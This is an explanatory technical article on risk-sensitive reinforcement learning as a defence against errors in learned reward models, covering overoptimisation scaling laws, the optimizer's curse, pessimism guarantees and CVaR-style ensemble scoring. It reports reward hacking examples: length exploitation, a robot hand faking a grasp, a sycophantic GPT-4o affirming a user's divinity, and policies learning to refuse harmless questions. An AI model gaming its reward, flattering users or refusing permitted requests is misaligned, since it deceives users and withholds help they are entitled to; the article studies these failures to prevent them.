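# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning as a safeguard against errors in learned reward models

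## Learned reward models and how optimisation exploits their errors

Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is a family of training methods that give bad outcomes more weight than a plain average would. AI safety researchers study these methods as protection against errors in *reward models*, which are functions that score behaviour and are used to train many AI systems. Developers usually cannot write a formula for what they want from a chatbot or a robot, so they fit a reward model to human judgements and train the system to score highly. The reward model is wrong in places, and training hard for high scores tends to produce behaviour that it overrates. This leads to *reward hacking*, in which the score rises while the *true reward*, meaning what the designers want, stays flat or falls. A risk-sensitive method estimates how uncertain the score is and trains the system on a deliberately low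 estimate of the score.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives numerical rewards. Its *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, gives the probability of action $y$ in situation $x$. The *return* is the total reward collected over time, usually with later rewards discounted, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Language models are a simple case, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The prompt is the situation, the whole answer is the action, and many methods treat each prompt as independent of the others. The return is then the reward $r(x,y)$ for answering prompt $x$ with $y$.

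Nobody observes that number directly. People find it fairly easy, though, to look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to a hidden reward:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, annotators should prefer each one 50% of the time. If one answer's reward is a point higher, they should prefer it 73% of the time, and with a two-point gap, 88% of the time. To fit the reward model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. This means maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all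 recorded comparisons.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no probability. A learned reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and researchers have to align the scales of two reward models before they can tell whether the models disagree.

### Two ways of optimising the score

The usual way to use a reward model is to go on training the language model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. The starting point, or *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is typically a model that has already learned to imitate example answers. The objective is

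$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new one often produces answers that the reference policy would hardly ever produce. The KL weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most implementations still use this penalty.

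The objective has an exact solution, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is each answer's original probability multiplied by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Practical algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) only approach this solution, by sampling answers, scoring them and making the higher-scoring ones slightly more probable at each step.

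*Best-of-n* samples $n$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one that the reward model scores highest, without training the policy further. This also shifts the distribution of answers, by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The divergence is about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) for 1,000 samples and about 10 nats for 60,000, so it grows slowly while the computation required grows in proportion to $n$.

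### The gold-reward experiment

People who optimised learned rewards had anecdotes of scores rising while quality fell, but measuring the effect was expensive because each measurement needed new human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score as the true reward, the *gold reward*. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model, by PPO or by best-of-n, and tracked both the smaller model's score and the gold reward.

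The learned score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, flattened, and then fell. This pattern is *overoptimisation*. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where the fitted constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. On the best-of-n curve the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and by $d = a/b$ the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues settled on that curve with data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it at up to $n = 60{,}000$, where it held, so it was a real prediction. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and a later decline. A larger policy gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

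In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. The reason for it is that the penalty depends only on distance, so it is the same whether the reward model is reliable about an unfamiliar answer or badly wrong.

### Why a good fit is not enough

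Fitting the reward model more closely to its data may not stop optimisation from exploiting its errors, because the fitting error is an average over the training answers, while optimisation concentrates the policy on a few of them.

Suppose a reward model gives 999 of every 1,000 answers from the reference policy the same, correct score and overrates the remaining one by one point. Its average error is 0.001 points. With best-of-n at $n = 1{,}000$, the overrated answer appears at least once in 63% of batches and is selected whenever it appears. Under the exact KL-regularised solution with $\beta = 0.1$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and it takes 96% of the probability. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same point more generally, arguing that ordinary regression error is the wrong measure for a reward that will be exponentiated.

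More data of the same kind need not help either. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work through the case of unlimited data. The fit then converges to the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that do best on answers from the reference policy. Training, however, moves the policy to some new $\pi$, and the parameters that do best on its answers are different ones, $\theta^*$. By definition

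$$L_\pi(\theta^\circ) \ge L_\pi(\theta^*),$$

where $L_\pi$ is the prediction error on answers from $\pi$, and the two sides typically agree only at the first step of training. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent the human reward exactly. If it could, one set of parameters would be right everywhere and the gap would close. For something as tangled as human preference the assumption is hard to avoid.

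Ackermann and colleagues then tested whether this *distribution shift* matters in practice. They retrained the reward model on the same labels, giving more weight to answers that the current policy was likely to produce. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, the share of summaries that a gold reward model scored above the dataset's own rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. Part of that gain came from resetting the reference policy at each round, which the method also does. In a smaller comparison with one random seed, resetting the reference alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method raised it to 71.7%.

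Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank correctly, but this measure can miss the errors that optimisation exploits. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak link between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, with reward models of similar accuracy producing quite different policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows one reason, which is that accuracy on a dataset may not carry over to the policy's own answers. A reward model trained entirely on answers from a public dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy it was meant to train. Training on the policy's own answers instead gave 63% on the dataset's pairs and 66% on the policy's. Reward models that did well on the dataset but badly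 on the policy's answers tended to cause reward hacking. Even on the policy's answers, a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers nearly equal scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones.

### Where the error comes from

**Too little data.** Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model of any size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but they could not find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $s$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons touches at most $2M$ answers and carries no information about the others, so the best a policy can do is choose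 the best answer among those $2M$. The largest of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. The gain in true reward therefore cannot exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed and $p$ is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. Moving further from the reference policy than about $\log(pM)$ buys nothing and risks overoptimisation.

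Real answers resemble one another and their rewards are not independent, so the law needed testing. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the peak gold score under best-of-n closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons ($R^2 = 0.992$), though $\log M$ fit nearly as well (0.990). Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fit much worse. More labels therefore raise the peak slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labelling cost by 500 but raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%.

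A reward model can correctly score answers that resemble its training data but misjudge others. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model learns to score longer answers higher, and a policy optimised against it produces answers far longer than people want, a problem they had seen in other experiments. They attribute the fall in their gold scores mainly to errors of this kind. Well-behaved random noise in the reward model's scores would waste some of the optimisation, but the gold score would keep rising.

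*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a reward model for harmlessness that gave high scores to refusals of harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. Policies trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness learned to refuse such questions. A second reward model, which was not used in training, penalised the same refusals. The problem did not arise on another dataset, where the prompts were harmful. The first reward model seems to have extended a rule that is correct for dangerous requests to harmless ones.

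Sometimes the reward model accurately predicts the annotators' judgements, but those judgements are systematically wrong. Annotators may choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. In an early experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it affirmed a user's claim to be a god. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when they overvalue a supportive or confident tone relative to accuracy.

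Annotators typically agree with one another on only 60–75% of comparisons, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), but random mistakes average out as labels accumulate. A shared bias is much more dangerous because it remains however many labels are collected. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that the harm can be severe, using a small example where the comparisons credit a state for the rewards it may lead to later as well as for its own. The best-fitting learned reward matches these comparisons perfectly and equals the long-run value of each state, up to a constant. A policy that is optimal for this learned reward earns an average true reward of −1, although a positive average is possible.

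Gold-reward experiments exclude errors that come from biased judges, because the gold model that supplies the labels also defines the true reward. Good results in these experiments therefore show only that a method copes with scarce data and unfamiliar behaviour.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Epistemic* uncertainty is the kind that more or better evidence can reduce. For example, a traveller at a bus stop who does not know whether the weekday or holiday timetable applies today can check the operator's website. Even with the right timetable, the traveller cannot look up whether traffic will make the bus five minutes late. This remaining chance in the outcome is *aleatoric* uncertainty.

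For an agent with a learned reward, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which reward function is right. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about outcomes when the reward function is known, such as whether a robot's wheel will slip or a language model will happen to sample a poor answer. An agent can be cautious about either, but caution about random outcomes does not help an agent that reliably pursues the wrong goal, so protection against reward-model error has to address epistemic uncertainty. All three sources of error are epistemic, but biased judgements call for better evidence, since more evidence of the same kind leaves the bias in place and can make the reward model look more certain than it should.

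When the evidence is compatible with a range of reward functions, standard practice is to optimise a single best guess or the average of several. The pessimistic alternative is to optimise a low estimate, for instance the average minus $\lambda$ times a measure of uncertainty such as the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Both policies are then judged by the true reward, which was not available in training. A cautious policy might avoid disasters and still do worse in typical cases, so a fair comparison has to measure both serious failures and typical performance. The question is whether optimising the low estimate gives higher true reward and fewer serious failures than optimising the average, given the same data and the same allowed divergence from the reference policy.

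## The argument for penalising uncertain reward

A method that optimises a low estimate of the reward avoids some answers that would have been good. The argument for accepting this loss starts from a problem with choosing the highest of several estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this problem for decision makers who estimate the value of several projects and pick the one that looks best. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, the estimate for the chosen project will tend to be too high, because a project is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated.

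### How choosing inflates the estimate

Suppose that several options are equally good and that the estimate of each option's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler calculated that the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 on average with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 2.5 for a hundred options.

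The options need not be equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_{i'} \;\ge\; V_{i'} - \mu_{i'}.$$

The first step holds because no option is truly better than $i'$, and the second because no estimate is higher than $V_{i^*}$. The right-hand side is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased, so the disappointment on the left-hand side is at least zero on average.

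The effect is smaller when the options clearly differ. With three options whose true values are two standard deviations apart, the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time. Smith and Winkler (2006) reported an average disappointment of 0.05 in this case, but later corrected this to 0.21 (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

Errors that all the options share reduce the effect too. An oil company comparing plans to develop one field may overestimate the amount of oil there, which inflates the estimated value of every plan without favouring any. Likewise, a reward model does no harm by scoring every answer ten points too high, but errors that differ from answer to answer are dangerous.

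### When the inflated estimate leads to a bad choice

The option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even if that estimate is inflated, when the options are otherwise alike and their estimates are equally uncertain. A penalty for uncertainty would then lower every estimate by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged. The penalty can help only when some estimates are less certain than others.

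Suppose a language model can return one familiar answer or any of 100 novel ones. The familiar answer has a true reward of 1, and the reward model's error on it has a standard deviation of 0.1. The novel answers all have a true reward of 0, and the errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The familiar answer will score close to 1, but the highest of the novel scores will be around 2.5. An agent that picks the highest-scoring answer will return the familiar one less than once in a million attempts. The answer it picks will typically have a predicted reward of about 2.5 and a true reward of 0.

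If the agent subtracts two standard deviations from every score, the familiar answer drops to about 0.8, so a novel answer needs an original score of about 2.8 to beat it. At least one of the hundred novel answers scores that high in 23% of cases. In the other 77%, the agent returns the familiar answer, which raises its average true reward from 0 to 0.77.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, describe the same failure in agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Suppose the agent estimates each action's value by averaging its recorded rewards. An action with a single record has a very noisy average and may look best for that reason alone. The errors in a policy's estimated value would cancel out on average if the policy had been chosen without looking at the data, but they do not when the agent uses the same data to estimate the values and to choose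 the policy. Jin and colleagues call this link between the policy and the errors a *spurious correlation*.

### A guarantee for the cautious policy

The example relies on particular numbers, but a general guarantee needs only a bound on the reward model's error. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true reward, $\hat r(x,y)$ the reward model's score, and $J(\pi)$ the average true reward of policy $\pi$. Suppose we know a function $b(x,y)$ such that

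$$|\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)| \le b(x,y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y.$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the average of $\hat r - b$. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[b].$$

The proof takes three steps:

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - b] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - b] \;\ge\; J(\pi) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[b].$$

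The first step holds because the true reward is at least $\hat r - b$. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximises the average of $\hat r - b$, and the third because $\hat r$ is never more than $b$ below the true reward. The same argument holds if the agent can choose only among certain policies, such as those within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, as long as $\pi$ is one of them.

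The loss depends on the uncertainty under $\pi$, the policy used for comparison, and not on the uncertainty under the policy that the agent ends up with. An agent that maximises $\hat r$ itself has a weaker guarantee. By similar steps, its policy $\pi_{\text{greedy}}$ satisfies

$$J(\pi_{\text{greedy}}) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[b] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{greedy}}}[b].$$

The last term can be very large, because an agent that ignores uncertainty can move to answers for which the reward model had almost no relevant training data.

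*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) treats the inequality for single decisions as folklore. Jin and colleagues proved a version for tasks with many steps. Their agent works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty at each one. It falls short of the best possible policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties along that policy's path. They assume nothing about how well the dataset covers the possible actions, but the guarantee is weak if the dataset covers the best policy badly, because the penalties are then large.

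Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extended the argument to reward models, which learn from comparisons instead of observed rewards. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the answer. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to $n$ comparisons gives an estimate of the weights, and with probability $1-\delta$ the true weights lie within a region around this estimate whose size is proportional to $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. The agent values each policy by the least favourable weights in that region. This value equals the estimated reward minus a penalty, which is small for answers whose features the comparisons have tested well.

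Zhu and colleagues also constructed a problem with only four actions in which the policy that maximises the estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, whatever the number of comparisons $n$. The cautious policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Their bound can be very wide in practice. When one answer is far better than another, annotators nearly always choose it, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. The bound therefore contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. For rewards between −5 and 5, this factor is about 150. Zhu and colleagues also note that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. They suggest the usual KL penalty as a rough substitute, although it does not account for how uncertain each score is.

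### The bound must hold wherever the optimiser can go

The first step of the proof applies the bound to $\hat\pi$, and nobody knows in advance which answers $\hat\pi$ will favour, so the reward model must not overrate *any* available answer by more than $b$. Even one answer overrated by more than $b$ may break the guarantee, because optimisation favours overrated answers. Underrating matters much less, because the third step needs $\hat r$ to be at most $b$ too low only on the answers that $\pi$ gives.

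This explains why the cautious agent in the example still failed 23% of the time. For any one novel answer, the reward model has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding an error bound of two standard deviations, but in 90% of cases it overrates at least one of the hundred by more than that. A bound of 3.3 standard deviations covers all of them in about 95% of cases, so the penalty has to grow with the number of candidates. With this wider bound, the cautious agent's answer is worth at least $1 - 2 \times 0.33 = 0.34$ whenever the bound holds. Since the novel answers are worth 0, the agent must then be returning the familiar one.

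Best-of-n chooses among $n$ sampled answers, but reinforcement learning can in principle reach any text the model can write. A bound that holds for all possible texts is easy to state if it can be enormous, but then it may rule out everything unfamiliar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), who apply the argument to best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution*, therefore want the penalised score to lie below the true reward, but only slightly below it for good answers. They prove that their penalty improves on ordinary best-of-n when the true reward is linear, under conditions they describe as somewhat strong.

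### The Bayesian objection

Smith and Winkler's own remedy for the optimiser's curse involves no risk aversion. They recommend combining each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value, and then choosing the option with the highest *posterior mean*, which is its average value given both the prior and the data. If the prior is normal with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the posterior mean is

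$$m_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V - m_0).$$

A precise estimate hardly moves, while a very noisy one moves most of the way to $m_0$. In the example, suppose the agent expects answers to have true rewards around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A novel answer's score of 2.5 shrinks to 0.5, but the familiar answer's score of 1 only to 0.96, so the agent returns the familiar answer even with no penalty for uncertainty.

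If the posterior is correct, a penalty can only reduce expected reward. Let $m(x,y)$ be the posterior mean of the true reward. Given the data, a policy's expected true reward is the average of $m$ under that policy, so no policy has a higher expected reward than the one that maximises this average. The estimate for the highest-scoring response is also no longer inflated, because $m$ already accounts for the chance that a high score is due to luck.

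Unnecessary caution can sacrifice a lot of reward. Suppose the true rewards of all the answers really do vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 novel scores is then typically about 3.5, and its posterior mean of about 1.8 is a sound estimate that exceeds the familiar answer's 1. An agent that subtracts two posterior standard deviations from each mean rates the novel answer at about 0.4 and the familiar one at 0.8, so it returns the familiar answer and gives up about 0.8 in expected reward.

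Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, develop this objection for *regret*, the shortfall from the best available action. They want a policy whose regret is small with high probability. In one of their examples, a sure action is worth exactly 0 and each of the others has a normal posterior with mean $\lambda\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\lambda = 2$, each uncertain action has a 98% chance of being better than the sure one. Yet an agent that subtracts $\lambda\sigma$ from each uncertain action's mean rates them all at 0 and, if it breaks the tie by choosing the sure action, gives up $2\sigma$ of expected reward. In simulations where the agents knew the correct prior, Petrik and colleagues found no penalty weight that gave lower regret than maximising the posterior mean.

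Regret counts a missed opportunity as heavily as a loss. An agent that gets 0 when it could have had 10 has the same regret as one that gets −10 when it could have had 0. Petrik and colleagues accept that penalising uncertainty is the right approach for someone who wants a good reward even in a bad case.

### Reasons for caution despite the objection

Anyone who still favours a penalty has to argue that the posterior is wrong or that losses matter more than equally large gains. Both arguments are plausible for learned rewards.

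The Bayesian remedy requires a prior, and Ben-Haim objects by asking "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning probability distributions. One answer is to estimate the prior from the data. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, both Smith and Winkler and a similar article published a year later use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates how much true values vary across a group of similar options. That works less well for a reward model under optimisation, because the policy moves towards answers unlike those in the data, and the variation among familiar answers may be a poor guide to these new ones.

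A penalty compensates for only some mistakes in the posterior. If the posterior correctly identifies which answers are uncertain but understates their uncertainty by half, a larger penalty weight can make up the difference. But if it assigns little uncertainty to an answer that the reward model badly overrates, the penalty will be too small to stop the agent from choosing that answer.

The second argument is that some failures are much worse than others. If the true reward reflected how bad each outcome is, the agent could maximise the average reward. But rewards learned from comparisons measure how consistently people prefer one answer to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of four points means annotators choose the better answer 98% of the time. The gap is the same whether the worse answer is clumsily written or gives dangerous medical advice, provided annotators reject it equally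 often. A designer who cares far more about avoiding the dangerous advice has a reason to be more cautious than the average score implies.

### Pessimism is not the only optimal rule

Researchers have also defended pessimism by showing that it is *minimax optimal*, which means that no other method has a substantially better worst case. Xiao and colleagues found that this does not single pessimism out. They considered a fixed dataset with $n_i$ observed rewards for each action $i$, and agents that choose the action with the highest value of

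$$\hat\mu_i + \frac{c}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average observed reward. A negative $c$ makes the agent pessimistic, a positive $c$ makes it optimistic, and $c = 0$ gives an agent that ignores uncertainty. No method can guarantee a regret much below $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of observations of the least-tried action. All three agents come within a logarithmic factor of that limit, provided that $c$ is not too large in either direction.

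A pessimistic method avoids the least-tried action even when it is the best one, while an optimistic one may choose it even when it is poor. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no method does nearly as well as possible on every problem. For any method, there is a problem on which its regret is many times that of another minimax-optimal method, and the ratio grows without limit as the data increase.

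This seems to conflict with the results of Jin and Zhu, who both call their pessimistic methods minimax optimal, only because they measure the worst case differently. Zhu and colleagues consider only problems in which the data cover the best policy reasonably well, and Jin and colleagues permit a larger loss when the data cover it badly. Pessimism does well by these standards because neither requires good performance from an agent whose data contain no information about the best actions.

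The case for optimism is stronger when the agent can keep collecting data. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, agents that explore usually add a bonus for uncertainty, because trying an uncertain action produces informative data. An agent with a fixed dataset cannot learn from its mistakes this way. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) studies agents that start with a fixed dataset and then continue to act and learn. By the minimax standard, the optimistic method matches the best achievable regret in this setting, while the pessimistic method does badly if the best action has the fewest records.

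### When the data favour pessimism

Defenders of pessimism can reply that its bad case is less common. According to Xiao and colleagues, a pessimist does well if the dataset covers at least one good action thoroughly, whereas an optimist needs thorough data on every action worse than some good one, so that it can rule them out. They compared regret bounds for the two agents when a random subset of the actions has plentiful data and the rest have one observation each. The pessimist has the better bound at least half the time with two actions, and in at least 99.6% of cases with ten actions, five of them well covered. Simulations of the agents' actual regret showed the same trend, and the pessimist had lower regret on nearly all problems with many actions.

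Language models fit this pattern well. No dataset covers the practically unlimited number of possible bad answers, but the reference policy already produces many decent answers, which resemble those annotators have compared.

Xiao and colleagues offer a second defence. They measure an agent's regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the value of the best action. By this standard, the pessimistic agent is nearly optimal, while the regret of an optimistic agent, or one that ignores uncertainty, can be arbitrarily many times larger.

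For safety, the most useful comparison may be with the reference policy. Setting $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the guarantee gives

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[b].$$

Cautious training can do little harm on average if the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's own answers and $b$ is large enough on other answers, however wrong the reward model is on those.

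Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, prove a related result for a method that lets the policy move less on answers whose reward is more uncertain. If the reward model's errors are independent and normal with known variances, the resulting policy is at most as likely to do worse than the reference policy as one trained with an ordinary limit on its movement. Because it assumes independent errors, the result does not cover biases that affect many answers at once. In a simulation with 1,000 possible answers and very unequal variances, the method cut the standard deviation of the true reward from 0.13 to 0.04, while the average hardly changed (4.644 compared with 4.643). When the variances were similar, the two methods performed about equally.

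If the data cover only mediocre answers, a pessimistic agent will tend to stay with them, and none of these results guarantees a better outcome. The remedy is better data, and the uncertainty estimate can help to choose which data to collect. Zhu and colleagues point out that the most informative comparisons to request are between answers whose difference the existing data cover worst.

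## Turning several reward estimates into one cautious score

An agent that optimises a low estimate of the reward needs a single score for each answer, but uncertainty about the reward is often expressed as several scores. Suppose developers have trained an ensemble of $k$ reward models and consider each equally likely to be right. Every answer then has $k$ scores, $R_1, \dots, R_k$. The developers must choose a formula to combine them, and their choice can change which answer ranks highest.

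In this example, ten reward models score two answers to the same prompt, one plain and one suspect. All ten score the plain answer at 0.9. Eight score the suspect answer at 2, and the other two score it at −1. Each formula below gives the plain answer a combined score of 0.9 because its ten scores are identical, so an agent will choose the suspect answer whenever that answer's combined score is above 0.9.

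### Formulas for a cautious score

Coste and colleagues compared three formulas. The *mean*, $\bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i$, is 1.4 for the suspect answer, so an agent that maximises the mean picks it. Averaging is not a cautious method, because a policy can still exploit one faulty model that scores an answer far too high. The *minimum*, $\min_i R_i$, is −1. It is never too high as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer, and it has no setting to tune, but it can be so conservative that performance suffers. The third formula subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

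$$\bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar R)^2.$$

The variance of the suspect answer's scores is 1.44, so a penalty weight of $\lambda = 1/2$ lowers its score to 0.68.

Two more formulas come from finance and use a tail fraction $\alpha$. The *quantile*, or value at risk (VaR), is the lowest number $z$ such that at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the scores are at or below $z$. CVaR is the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the scores. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the four lowest scores for the suspect answer are −1, −1, 2 and 2. The quantile is the highest of these, 2, while CVaR is their average, 0.5.

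*Entropic risk* uses all the scores but gives low ones exponentially more influence:

$$-\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big).$$

A smaller $\beta$ makes the score more cautious. Some works, such as *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026), use the inverse parameter, for which a value near zero gives the plain mean. For the suspect answer at $\beta = 1$, the entropic score is $-\log(0.8e^{-2} + 0.2e) \approx 0.43$.

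| Formula | Setting | Score of suspect answer | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | $\alpha = 0.4$ | 2 | suspect |
| Mean | none | 1.4 | suspect |
| Mean minus $\lambda$ × variance | $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.68 | plain |
| CVaR | $\alpha = 0.4$ | 0.5 | plain |
| Entropic risk | $\beta = 1$ | 0.43 | plain |
| Minimum | none | −1 | plain |

Most of these choices depend on the parameter values. The agent would switch back to the suspect answer with a $\lambda$ below about 0.35, a CVaR tail fraction above about 0.55 or an entropic $\beta$ above about 1.85. If each model really is equally likely to be right, caution also lowers the expected reward. The suspect answer is then worth 1.4 on average, and an agent that rejects it gives up half a point to avoid a one-in-five chance of −1.

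### Why CVaR is usually preferable to the quantile

The quantile is the score at the edge of the tail, so it does not depend on how bad the scores beyond that edge are. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the two low scores could fall from −1 to −100 and the quantile would still be 2, while CVaR would drop from 0.5 to −49. The quantile can also jump as $\alpha$ increases. It is −1 for any $\alpha$ up to 0.2 and 2 for any larger one, whereas CVaR rises gradually.

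*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives a starker example, using costs instead of rewards. One option costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The other costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. A robot that minimises VaR, here the cost at the edge of the worst 30% of outcomes, compares 2 with 1.99 and chooses the second option. It accepts a 20% chance of losing ten billion to save 0.01. A robot that minimises CVaR chooses the first option. In 2014, the Basel Committee of banking regulators also replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

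CVaR is also much easier to optimise. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, study agents that infer a reward function from demonstrations and remain unsure which one is right. Finding the policy with the best quantile is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. For CVaR, they use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) introduced in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*. Written for rewards, it is

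$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(\eta - R_i,\, 0)\Big\}.$$

For a threshold $\eta$, the formula divides the average shortfall below $\eta$ by $\alpha$ and subtracts the result from $\eta$. For the suspect answer with $\alpha = 0.4$, a threshold of 1 gives 0, a threshold of 2 gives 0.5 and a threshold of 3 gives −1. The CVaR is the maximum, 0.5, and the threshold that attains it, 2, is the quantile.

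An optimiser can therefore search for the policy and the threshold together, without first working out where the tail begins. If a policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, its expected return under each reward function is linear in those frequencies. Every local optimum of the joint search is then a global optimum, and with a finite number of reward functions the search becomes a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

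The exact formula for CVaR also matters for small ensembles. Many papers define CVaR as the average of all values at or below the quantile, but Brown and colleagues warn that this definition works only for continuous distributions. In the ten-model example, every score is at or below the 40% quantile of 2, so this definition would average all ten scores and return 1.4, which is the plain mean and involves no caution.

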